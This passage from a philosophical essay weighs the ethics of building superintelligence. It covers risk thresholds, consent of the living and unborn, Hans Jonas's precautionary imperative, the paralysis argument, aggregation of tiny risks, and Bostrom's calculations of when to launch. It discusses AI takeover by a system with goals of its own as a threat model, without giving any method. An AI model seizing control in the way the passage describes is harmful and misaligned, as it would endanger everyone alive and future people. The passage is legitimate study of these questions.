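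Some readers took this for an estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was not, though his estimate was similar. He gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He later became more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he admitted he had not seen as far ahead as they had and said that the least he could do was update his views.

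A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths. It seems terrible to accept that risk for answers to questions about physics and consciousness, however much one would like to know them. Häggström describes a different tradeoff, in which people accept the 2% partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. This is easier to defend because it weighs the expected deaths against lives that AI might save.

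In either form, the parameter is a limit on the risk from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 34 such releases is 0.98<sup>34</sup> ≈ 0.503, and the chance of surviving 35 is

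0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.493.

So after 35 releases, humanity would more probably be extinct than alive.

Independence means that the outcome of one release has no bearing on the next, which is hard to believe, because companies train successive models in similar ways. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is sound and every release is safe, and a 10% chance that it is unsound and every release has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The first release then carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, as before. But the chance of surviving all 35 is

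0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.90.

The total risk is about 10% instead of 51%. Each safe release is also evidence that the method is sound, so after ten safe releases the risk from the eleventh is about 0.2%.

This doesn't justify a limit of 2% per release. In the example, the developers' risks soon fall well below the limit, so they could release something riskier, whose risk was again 2% given everything they had learned so far. If they did this every time, their chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup> whether or not the risks were related, because the chance of surviving a series is the product of the chances of surviving each step, given survival of the earlier ones. A rule that permits a 2% risk at every step therefore permits a total risk of 51% over 35 releases. Developers do in fact make each generation of models more capable than the last, and the good behaviour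 of models too weak to take over is poor evidence of how models that could take over would behave.

To keep the total risk to 2% over 35 releases, developers would have to limit the risk from each release to about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700. They would also need to know how many releases were coming and agree on how to divide that 2% among rival companies.

### Asking the living

Aaronson can choose a Faust parameter for himself, but a catastrophe would also kill people who would have accepted no risk. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, and one might expect the same rule to apply to an AI company.

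*Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) mentions scale as one of the most prominent differences between the two fields, since a medical decision typically involves a single patient. If everyone alive could veto a new AI system, and only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would veto it. The same rule would stop most power stations, airports and dams. Yet Häggström, following Hansson, accepts that anything short of a veto is not really informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

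Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. They did not ask everyone affected for permission, and few people now wish they had been stopped. But none of these inventions had a serious chance of killing everyone. People could see what cars did, pass traffic laws and build safer cars, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make such corrections.

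Häggström proposes democratic consent as a substitute for individual consent. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is central to the campaign and voters understand it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. This seems a reasonable minimum, given that even a successful superintelligence would transform everyone's life, but it has two weaknesses. First, voters in one country cannot consent for people in others, who would also die. Second, a minority usually has reason to accept defeat because it can try to reverse the decision at the next election, but no later vote could reverse extinction. A majority that voted to accept a 2% risk would also impose it on everyone who voted against it.

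### Asking the unborn

Future people cannot vote on a system or veto it. Jonas (1972) writes in *Technology and Responsibility* that "the non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless". By the time they can complain, the people responsible will be gone.

Asking what future people would agree to if we could consult them does not help us decide whether we may impose a risk on them. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients, and it works fairly well because the treatment is for the patient's own good. By the same reasoning, future people would presumably agree to a risk that made them safer overall and refuse one that only enriched their ancestors. But we reach both answers by first working out what is good for them and then supposing that they would agree to it.

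Later generations may well thank us for taking the risk if it succeeds, but their gratitude would not be evidence that the gamble was fair, because if it had failed, they would not exist to complain. Similarly, a drunk driver's children may be glad of the lift if they get home safely, but that does not show that he was right to drive them.

Another possibility is to appoint representatives for future people, with the power to demand information, argue against a release or delay it. They might do a lot of good, since governments otherwise hear only from people with votes and money. But living people would have to choose them, and future people could not dismiss them for doing the job badly. Representatives would also be limited in what they could agree to. A guardian may consent to an operation that a child needs, but not to one that endangers the child for the guardian's profit. Similarly,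 a representative could approve an AI system that made future people safer, but could not agree to risk their lives for the benefit of people alive today.

### Jonas's imperative

Jonas thought that decisions on this scale needed a new moral principle. Older moral rules, such as the command to love one's neighbour, applied to people who were alive at the same time and had some dealings with each other. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects that nobody could foresee. Modern technology has effects that accumulate, are often irreversible and reach people far in the future. Jonas therefore proposes an imperative, which he words in four ways:

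- Our actions must be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.
- They must not destroy the possibility of such life in the future.
- We must not compromise the conditions that humanity needs to continue indefinitely on Earth.
- Our present choices must also aim at "the future wholeness of Man".

Jonas contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on maxims we could will as universal laws. Kant's test is whether willing a maxim as a universal law leads to a contradiction, and Jonas sees none in the idea of humanity coming to an end, or of people today trading the existence of later generations for their own happiness. The duty to ensure that humanity continues must therefore have another source, which Jonas thought could only be metaphysical. He admitted in 1972 that he was stuck, because modern science had undermined the possible foundations for such a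 duty.

Seven years later, Jonas offered an answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, whose publisher stresses that its ethics rests on metaphysics and not on religion. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) sets out the reasoning in *The Heuristics of Fear*. Jonas holds that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that being is better than non-being. Humans can also take responsibility for what they do. Since there could be no responsibility in the world without them, he concludes that their first responsibility is to ensure that they continue to exist, whether or not their past conduct merits it.

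Jonas thinks humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness. In his view, this duty is not owed to the people who would never exist if humanity died out, so he avoids the puzzle about whom extinction wrongs.

Having responsibilities does not mean that we must keep responsibility in existence. Doctors, for example, have a duty to treat the sick, but no duty to make sure that there are always sick people to treat. Jonas therefore also needs his claim that a world with purposes is better than one without, which is hard to accept if the purposes lead only to torment. If machines could take responsibility, a world with machines in place of humans might also satisfy his argument.

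Jonas's imperative deals well, though, with the case of Mira, who is mostly happy but lives under AI systems that nobody can overrule. Jonas thought we should protect later people's capacity to be responsible agents more than their happiness, and he feared that technology could destroy that capacity. The word "genuine" in his imperative covers this concern. On his view, a world where machines decided everything would be a catastrophe even if every human in it was content.

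### Putting the bad forecast first

Jonas holds that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. He allows that a leader may sometimes risk a whole nation to save it from a supreme evil, such as conquest by a murderous enemy, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable. He also holds that when forecasts about a technology conflict, we should give the bad ones priority over the good ones. Because our power to act exceeds our power to predict, he writes, ignorance "becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint".

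Jonas calls the accompanying method a heuristics of fear. People often discover what they value only when they see it threatened, so imagining a disaster can show them what is worth protecting. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas did not want fear to paralyse people and rejected only headlong progress, not "guarded progress itself". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, reports that Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but that scholars generally credit him with laying the theoretical foundation for the principle, which lawmakers later adopted in various forms.

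A forecast of disaster is meant to prevent what it predicts, so its failure to come true does not discredit it. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's remark that it would be extremely unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. This is fair to forecasters whose warnings people heeded, but forecasters who were simply wrong can use the same defense. Aaronson worries that if people treat every rude or mistaken chatbot as a dangerous failure, the public will stop listening before the real danger arrives.

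The Brazilian philosopher Fernando Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, applies Jonas's priority to AI. He defends Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium because he thinks the mere possibility that AI will destroy humanity is enough to require one. In his view, if the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, we and our children die and later generations never exist. If the enthusiasts are right and everybody stops, we lose only some technological progress and some competition between companies.

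The mere possibility of catastrophe cannot be enough to make an action wrong. Even crossing a street has a remote possibility of leading to the end of the world, so a ban on every action that might destroy humanity would forbid everything. Hansson's requirement of some actual evidence is more sensible. Henriques could meet it, since he also cites a 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median probability of 10% that humans would fail to stop advanced AI from causing extinction or a similar disaster.

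### When restraint is dangerous too

Aaronson's main example of misplaced caution is the opposition to nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Campaigners feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and were certain that they were saving the future. Aaronson thinks they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped to cause the present climate crisis. He adds, half seriously, that they would have saved civilisation after all if global warming turned out to be all that prevented another ice age.

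The example shows that a forecast of harm may be about what happens *without* a technology. Jonas could reply that reactor accidents are local, so his rule would have favoured the forecast about the climate if the campaigners had known about it. But he could not give this reply if a technology might prevent a catastrophe as large as the one it might cause. Henriques's comparison leaves out this possibility, so the last column below adds it.

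| | AI would destroy humanity | AI would be safe | AI would be safe and would prevent another existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | Humanity ends | Humanity gains the benefits | Humanity survives |
| Never build it | Humanity survives | Humanity misses the benefits | Humanity ends |

Both choices could now end in disaster. We cannot choose between them by fear alone, and a ban on gambling with humanity would rule out both. We have to ask how probable each disaster is, which Jonas had hoped to avoid.

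Suppose that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and that a safe superintelligence would halve it. If building the superintelligence carries a risk *a*, the total risk with it is *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.05, which is less than 10% as long as

*a* < 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Under these assumptions, people who care only about humanity's survival should accept a 5% risk from AI rather than never build it. Those who think it worse to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one would accept less risk. These figures are invented. Aaronson estimates that AI is about as likely to save humanity as to end it, but his estimates are hardly better supported.

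Enforcing restraint may also be dangerous. Aaronson points out that restricting a technology takes government force, and he cites the war on drugs as a warning. Jonas doubted that democracies could look far enough ahead, and he discussed tyranny and political deception as possible ways to avert ecological disaster. Some critics have therefore called him an authoritarian. Dinneen and Franzini Tibaldeo reply that he meant these passages as warnings of what might follow if free people did not restrain themselves in time. If so, the passages are a reason to act early but also to be careful about how, since a regime powerful enough to suppress AI everywhere could take away the freedom that Jonas wanted to preserve.

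The objection that a superintelligence could reduce other dangers is strongest against never building one, and much weaker against building one later. If the other dangers pose a 10% risk of catastrophe over a century, they pose about a 1% risk over a decade, and a superintelligence that halved that risk would lower it by about half a percentage point. A ten-year delay would therefore make humanity safer if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. But some people who are old or ill might die during the delay, before a superintelligence could help them.

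## Whether a duty not to harm distant people forbids too much

Most people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty of beneficence. This belief is harder to defend if the duty not to harm covers everyone who will live after us, because almost everything we do harms some of them.

### A trip to the supermarket

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, ask what this duty implies for someone who drives to the supermarket to buy milk. The car briefly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Since even a slight delay can change which child is conceived, each trip carries a significant risk of changing who is born.

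The new people will affect others, partly by driving. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Suppose that, over the generations, the trip replaces 10,000 motorists with 10,000 others. The newcomers will have about

10,000 × 3.5 × 0.003 = 105

fatal accidents, and the motorists they replace would have had about as many. The driver has therefore caused roughly a hundred deaths and prevented roughly a hundred others. The argument then runs as follows:

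1. Ordinary acts cause a great many later harms and benefits that nobody can foresee.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
3. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to benefit people.
4. The unforeseeable effects of an act matter far more than the milk, or anything else its agent can foresee.
5. So people should do as little as possible.

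Non-consequentialists, who think an act's results are not all that matters, usually accept that doing harm is worse in both of these ways. Philippa Foot describes a case in which you are driving to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over and killing someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must stop. If they are right, the reason not to kill one person must be stronger than the reason to save five. The claim that killing is worse than letting die isn't enough to explain this, because by driving on you would also actively save five people.

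This produces paralysis. Suppose each fatal accident counts as one death, and causing a death weighs twice as much as allowing one or saving a life. Driving saves 105 lives and causes 105 deaths, so it scores 105 − 2 × 105 = −105. If the driver stays at home, similar numbers of people die and survive, but the driver only allows this, so staying at home scores zero. The drive would therefore be justified only if the milk were worth more than 105 lives.

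MacAskill and Mogensen compare a trip to buy milk to shaking a sealed box that contains two enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills somebody, and you get a dollar for shaking the box. On the usual non-consequentialist view, you must not shake it. They also mention, without recommending it, the ideal death in Jain ethics, which is to sit motionless until one starves, harming no living thing. They think it is absurd to prohibit ordinary acts like the trip, so something in the usual view must be wrong. This matters for AI because a principle is a poor reason not to build a superintelligence if it also forbids buying milk.

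### Unforeseen harms and other people's choices

James Lenman thinks that we can ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. But "foresee" is hard to define here. If an effect is foreseeable only when its probability reaches some threshold, we could ignore the risk of pressing a button whose chance of killing one person is just below it. Yet if we learned that the button had the same chance of killing a million people, we would have to reconsider. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that the driver can foresee that somebody will be hurt, though not who or when. Someone who pours a chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, is not excused by being unable to foresee those details.

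MacAskill and Mogensen argue against excusing the person who bought milk by holding the later motorists responsible for their accidents. They give the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator will do the killing and would otherwise buy from a competitor. A long and obscure chain of causes is no excuse either. Suppose a conjuror shows you a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms and says that pressing a button on top will cause a woman in the front row to die. If you press it and she dies, you have killed her.

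A more promising reply is that the trip makes nobody's prospects worse. It is as likely to save any particular person as to injure them, and the driver gets some milk, so perhaps everyone could accept it beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would result in the deaths of a greater number of patients inside. Buying it still seems wrong, even though everyone in the town would be more likely to survive with it, since each is more likely to be a patient than the pedestrian.

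Chappell, in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the strict duty covers only harms we intend or use as a means. This is roughly the doctrine of double effect. The driver neither wants nor uses the later accidents, so the trip would be permissible. But someone who runs over the person on the path doesn't intend that death or use it to save the five, so the strict duty wouldn't cover it either. The suggestion would also loosen the duty on AI developers, who do not want a catastrophe and would gain nothing from one. Their duty not to harm would be no stricter than their duty to help, though they would still have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the danger.

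Chappell suspects that we object so strongly to killing the person on the path because we can picture the victim, whereas distant victims are only statistics to us. That may explain some of our reaction, but the cases also differ in risk. Driving on would certainly kill the person on the path, while the trip to the supermarket doesn't seem to make anyone's death more likely.

### Raising somebody's risk

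Unruh bases a reply on this difference. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall. She clearly shouldn't. Now suppose a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one, which is just as likely to fall but at a different moment. If her rock hits a car, she has injured the people inside, but she hasn't put anybody on the motorway in greater danger than before.

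*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) concludes that when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, reasons against doing harm are no stronger than reasons against allowing it. Driving to the supermarket is such an act, as is swapping the rocks. Similarly, an online essay, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, describes a driver who unknowingly cuts off a bank robber in traffic. The robbery happens a few minutes later and unfolds differently, but the driver has not harmed its victims.

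Anyone who gives this reply has to explain what is wrong with the ambulance, even though it improves everyone's chances of survival. Unruh answers that it still raises everyone's risk of one particular harm, being run over by an ambulance. A better chance of reaching hospital compensates people for that risk but doesn't remove it. Similarly, a company whose product causes one cancer and prevents another has a reason not to sell it, even if its customers are no less healthy overall.

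The answer depends on how finely we distinguish harms. Driving to the supermarket makes a collision slightly more likely, and if we treated every kind of collision as a separate harm, the duty might again forbid almost everything we do. Still, this seems the best of the replies, because it permits ordinary life without permitting us to harm people for the greater good.

### At the service of posterity

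MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. The milk is too trivial to justify the trip, given the trip's long-run effects. But some acts, such as work to prevent an engineered pandemic, aim to improve the long-run future itself. The reasons for these acts are not trivial in the same way, so the acts may be permissible. Everything else remains forbidden, so to escape paralysis "your every motion must be at the service of posterity".

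They admit that this solution is extraordinarily demanding. Non-consequentialists often object that utilitarianism asks too much of people, and those who accept this solution would have to give up that objection.

Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, shows how much utilitarianism might ask. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves

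10<sup>16</sup> × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000

expected lives. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would have to prefer this to saving 99 million people today. Moral philosophers usually assume that utilitarianism tells the rich to give most of their money to the poor. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that it might even recommend moving money from poor to rich, because the rich earn higher returns on it and later generations might gain from the growth.

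Those who care about average well-being face similar demands. Suppose a trillion people will live in all of history, each with a well-being of 10, except that 1,000 of them have an illness that would reduce their well-being to zero. Curing them would add 10,000 units. If 900 billion people are still to be born, a one-in-nine-million chance of making their lives 1% better adds just as much in expectation. Even someone who sees no reason to create happy people could have large duties to prevent suffering. Tay-Sachs disease kills about one American baby in 320,000 after a terrible illness. At that rate, it would kill about 31 billion of 10<sup>16</sup> future people.

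*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* raises a further problem for the solution that MacAskill and Mogensen favour. Whatever makes a long human future more likely also makes a future full of suffering more likely, so if harm counts for much more than benefit, preventing extinction may itself be forbidden. This objection seems sound, at least against anyone who holds a strong version of this asymmetry between harm and benefit, but it does not apply to work aimed at reducing future suffering.

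Unruh doesn't need this solution and accepts only limited obligations to make the future safer. A duty not to build dangerous AI is even less demanding for most people, who can fulfil it without doing anything.

### What the developers foresee

A company that trains a superintelligence will also change who is born, and so cause some accidents and prevent others. Nobody has any reason to think it will cause more than it prevents, or the reverse, so the company can ignore these effects for the same reason the driver can. Similarly, one could make up a story in which buying milk destroys the world as easily as one in which it saves the world. But the company also creates a danger that it can describe in advance, a takeover by a system with goals of its own, and some of the people building these systems fear this themselves.

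On Unruh's view, this difference is decisive, because releasing the system would raise everyone's risk of dying in a takeover. If the system also cured heart disease, that would be a reason to release it, but the company would still be exposing people to a new danger. An engineer who writes a spam filter is in much the same position as the driver, and so is an AI developer if there is no more reason to expect the system to cause a takeover than to prevent one. Whether the duty forbids releasing a system therefore depends on evidence about that system, and not just on the fact that AI will have enormous effects.

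The case of a system that would prevent other catastrophes is less clear. If death in a pandemic and death in a takeover are different harms, releasing the system raises everyone's risk of death in a takeover. If both count as death in a global catastrophe, releasing it might lower everyone's overall risk of that harm. Unruh describes a town that buys another ambulance but also trains its drivers, so that its ambulances cause no more accidents than before. This is permissible, presumably because both measures affect the same kind of accident. By that standard, a developer could make up for releasing a riskier system by making its other systems safer, but not by preventing pandemics.

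### Whether the system's own choices excuse its maker

A superintelligence that seized control would be choosing what to do, so its makers might say they had only *enabled* the harm, meaning they had made it possible for another agent to do it. Warren Quinn suggested that our special reasons against doing harm might not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly traceable to other people's wrongdoing.

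This excuse fails if the system is only a complicated mechanism, because its maker is then like the person who presses the conjuror's button. If the system is a responsible agent, its maker is more like the arms trader. Foot thought that having someone killed is not strictly killing them but seems morally just the same. The AI in the ambulance falls between these two cases, because it controls the vehicle but has no moral responsibility, and the town is still not permitted to buy it. Perhaps that is only because the AI replaces a human driver, who would not be allowed to run anyone over. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that they think the town would still not be permitted to buy it if the law required every vehicle to drive itself, so that the AI replaced nobody.

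The arms trader example may show less than intended. One could hold that the trader would be an accomplice to murder but would not personally harm the victims, and that reasons against complicity are weaker than reasons against killing. But the maker of an AI system is more deeply involved than the trader, because the system gets its aims from the developer's training, whereas the dictator already had murderous aims. A better comparison is someone who breeds a dog, trains it badly and lets it loose in a playground, since that person does more than enable any bites that follow.

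Parents also create agents and influence their aims. Unruh thinks that a woman who gives birth to a future poisoner does not harm his victim, because the poisoning is neither a direct nor a reasonably foreseeable result of the birth. Developers who expect an AI takeover, or think one fairly likely, cannot claim that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

The developer has a somewhat better excuse when a criminal uses its released model to design a deadly germ, because it has supplied a tool to someone with their own aims. It can still be at fault, as the arms trader is, but that depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the crime.

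### A tiny chance for everyone or one certain death

Even if we have duties to future people, those duties might be very weak. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this follows from a common view about whom we should help. Suppose a driverless train is about to kill a man lying on the track, and a bystander can stop it but will make the passengers late. It seems she must stop it however many passengers there are, which suggests that we must not add up small complaints until they outweigh a large one. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, measuring each by how much better off the person would have been under another option.

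Suppose a health ministry has money for one of two things. It can treat a woman who will live 50 more years if treated and will certainly die otherwise. Or it can pay for AI safety research that lowers, by one in a million, everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2100. If ten billion people will be alive then, the research would save 10,000 lives in expectation. But it adds only about 26 minutes to the life expectancy of a person with 50 years left, so the woman's claim is a million times as strong as anybody else's. These are *ex ante* claims, which depend on the risk each person faces beforehand. If the ministry compares them one by one, it has to treat her.

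Some philosophers allow people's claims to be added together, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the competing claim. They might save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, because quadriplegia is serious enough to be relevant to a claim against dying. Curran, drawing on Alex Voorhoeve, proposes a test of relevance. Your claim is relevant to another person's only if you would be permitted to protect your own interest rather than give it up to save them. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road, and nobody else can help. Crossing carries a tiny risk of killing him, but he ought to cross anyway. By this test, a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to someone else's probable death, and even ten billion such risks together do not outweigh it.

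On Curran's view, judging claims *ex post*, by what actually happens to someone, whoever that turns out to be, does not strengthen the case for the research. It would if each of the ten billion people faced a separate risk, because the ministry could then be almost sure that the research would save about 10,000 of them, each with as strong a claim as the woman. But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everybody or nobody, so the research has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people and otherwise saves no one. Curran therefore counts ten billion claims against death but discounts each by 99.9999%, which makes them as weak as before.

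Curran considers a troubling consequence of this reasoning in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. In one case, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's ten million inhabitants, and the government can either protect them or treat one dying patient, Donald. It surely ought to protect the city, but the inhabitants' claims seem too weak to outweigh Donald's.

Curran suggests that we should judge a government's disaster programmes as a whole. If it protected people against 10,000 independent dangers of this kind, the chance that at least one would strike is

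1 − 0.9995<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.993.

The government could then be almost certain of saving lives. With projects that each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, it would need about three million of them to be even 95% sure. That may explain why disaster planning differs from some work on the far future, but a country with only 20 such volcanoes would have about a 1% chance of saving anybody with its programme, and it should still protect its cities. So it is hard to believe that small risks to very many people can never outweigh one certain death. Curran acknowledges that some readers will draw this conclusion, and suggests that there may be no consistent theory on which we should save the man on the track and may also guard against catastrophes.

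### Complaints against whoever creates the danger

Unlike the ministry, an AI company might create the danger from AI. Curran's argument is about duties to help, but it also has some bearing on complaints against the company. Curran also discusses a flight path that would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. Using the route seems permissible, which suggests that a complaint against someone who creates a risk also shrinks with the probability of harm. If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person with 50 years left would lose only 26 minutes of expected life. Someone who refused to add these complaints together could permit the model's release for the sake of a fairly modest benefit to one person.

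If the company instead imposes a 5% chance of death on everyone alive, a person with 50 years left loses two and a half expected years. Harry would not have to take a 5% risk of death to save the child, so by Curran's test, complaints about such a risk are relevant even to a claim to avoid certain death. Anyone who adds up relevant complaints must count eight billion of them, which together represent 400 million expected deaths.

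A philosopher who only ever compares one person's complaint with another's could still side with the company. Suppose that only the new system can save a certain patient, who would otherwise lose 50 years of life. Even if we double the complaint of each person the company endangers, because the company is doing harm, it is equivalent to losing only five years. The patient's complaint is therefore stronger, whether the company endangers one bystander or all of humanity. This conclusion is so hard to accept that it counts against the method.

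The company also cannot justify the risk by saying, *ex post*, that it doesn't expect anybody to die because there is a 95% chance that nobody will. The man who fires a revolver at his sleeping neighbour wouldn't expect to kill her either if only one of twenty chambers were loaded. Whether we can reasonably expect to save someone may matter when we choose whom to help, but it cannot determine whether we may put people in danger.

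### People who will probably never exist

The living have a 5% risk of death to complain about. Future people seem to have much less, because any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist. Suppose that a couple are sure to conceive on a certain night, and that each of 200 million sperm has an equal chance of fertilising the egg. The chance that one particular possible child will exist and then die in the catastrophe is

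0.05 / 200,000,000 = 0.00000000025.

If the catastrophe would cost that child 50 years, the expected loss is about 0.4 seconds. In a comment on *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a reader suggests that such people have extraordinarily weak claims beforehand for this reason. But the reader doubts that this is a complete explanation. Someone who breeds animals for a factory farm knows that the animals will probably have bad lives, even though no particular animal was likely to exist.

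The claim looks quite different if we describe its holder as "the couple's first child". If the couple has an 80% chance of having a child before the catastrophe would happen, the chance that their first child will exist and die in it is 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, nearly as high as the risk to a living person.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, defends a view of this kind. Floris calls future people "expected persons" if they are sufficiently likely to exist, whichever individuals they turn out to be, and holds that they have rights against us now. On this view, if we ignore climate change for the sake of trivial benefits, we wrong the people who will live 2,000 years from now, even if a later generation prevents the damage.

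Floris nevertheless gives living people a higher moral status at present, because expected persons matter only because actual persons do, and holds that the living should come first when equally weighty interests conflict. This is less convincing. If engineers leave a flaw in a water system and the accident happens, they will injure an actual woman, whose health will then matter as much as anyone's. We have already reduced the risk from 5% to 4% to allow for the possibility that the couple's first child will never exist. Reducing the claim again because the child is only an expected person would count the same uncertainty twice.

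Describing people by their place in a family helps only those who are eventually born. If a system killed everyone before the couple had a child, "the couple's first child" would refer to nobody.

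## What is lost by waiting or by never building

While we hold back from building a superintelligence, people keep dying from other causes. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and the effects of old age. If a superintelligence could save all of them, a ten-year delay would result in about 620 million preventable deaths, whereas a 5% risk of killing everyone alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Never building one might also deprive future people of longer lives, greater wealth and protection from other dangers. This is the strongest argument against a duty not to build one, because it rests on the same concern for human life as the duty does.

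### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is wrong to compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, as critics of the AI companies often do, because forgoing it would not make us safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since all of us are on course to die within decades.

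His heart patient can expect to live several more months without an operation, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal attack. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. A more skilful surgeon might become available later, but the patient could die waiting.

The analogy leaves out a difference between one person's death and extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis, points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but that extinction would kill the children too. A father might accept a dangerous operation partly because he knows his daughter will be all right if it fails. If the operation endangered her as well, he might refuse it, even if his own chances were the same.

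### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He takes the average person to have about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

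(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So launching would lengthen the average person's expected life even if it were 96% likely to kill everybody. In reply to a reader, Bostrom says he picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but the result doesn't depend much on it. With 400 years instead, the break-even risk would still be 90%. Even if superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

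The calculation assumes that everybody gets the treatment. Suppose that only 1% of people did, and that the rest lived as long as before. The average would then be

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years,

and launching would raise it at any risk below about 25%. But 99% of people would be accepting up to a one-in-four chance of death for no benefit to themselves. A rise in average life expectancy is a good reason to take a risk only if the people who bear the risk also share in the gain.

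### When to launch

A patient who doesn't want an operation today may still want it next year. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people continue to die of other causes at a fixed rate. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before a launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. It follows from his equations that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

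(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved.

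The wait before launch is eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the launch still has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

The table shows the waits Bostrom calculates for an initial risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one more.

| Assumptions | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
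|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount later years of their lives at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each additional year of life matters less than the one before | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting here means giving less weight to a person's own later years, not to the deaths of later people. It favors a longer wait because centuries of extra life lose much of their value, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better quality of life favors a shorter wait, since delay then postpones something more desirable. If the improvement is large enough, discounting itself becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

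The last row takes into account that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for winning. This makes people more cautious, though not dramatically. Bostrom also cites the economist Charles Jones, who found that people could tolerate much more risk from AI if it reduced mortality as well as making them richer.

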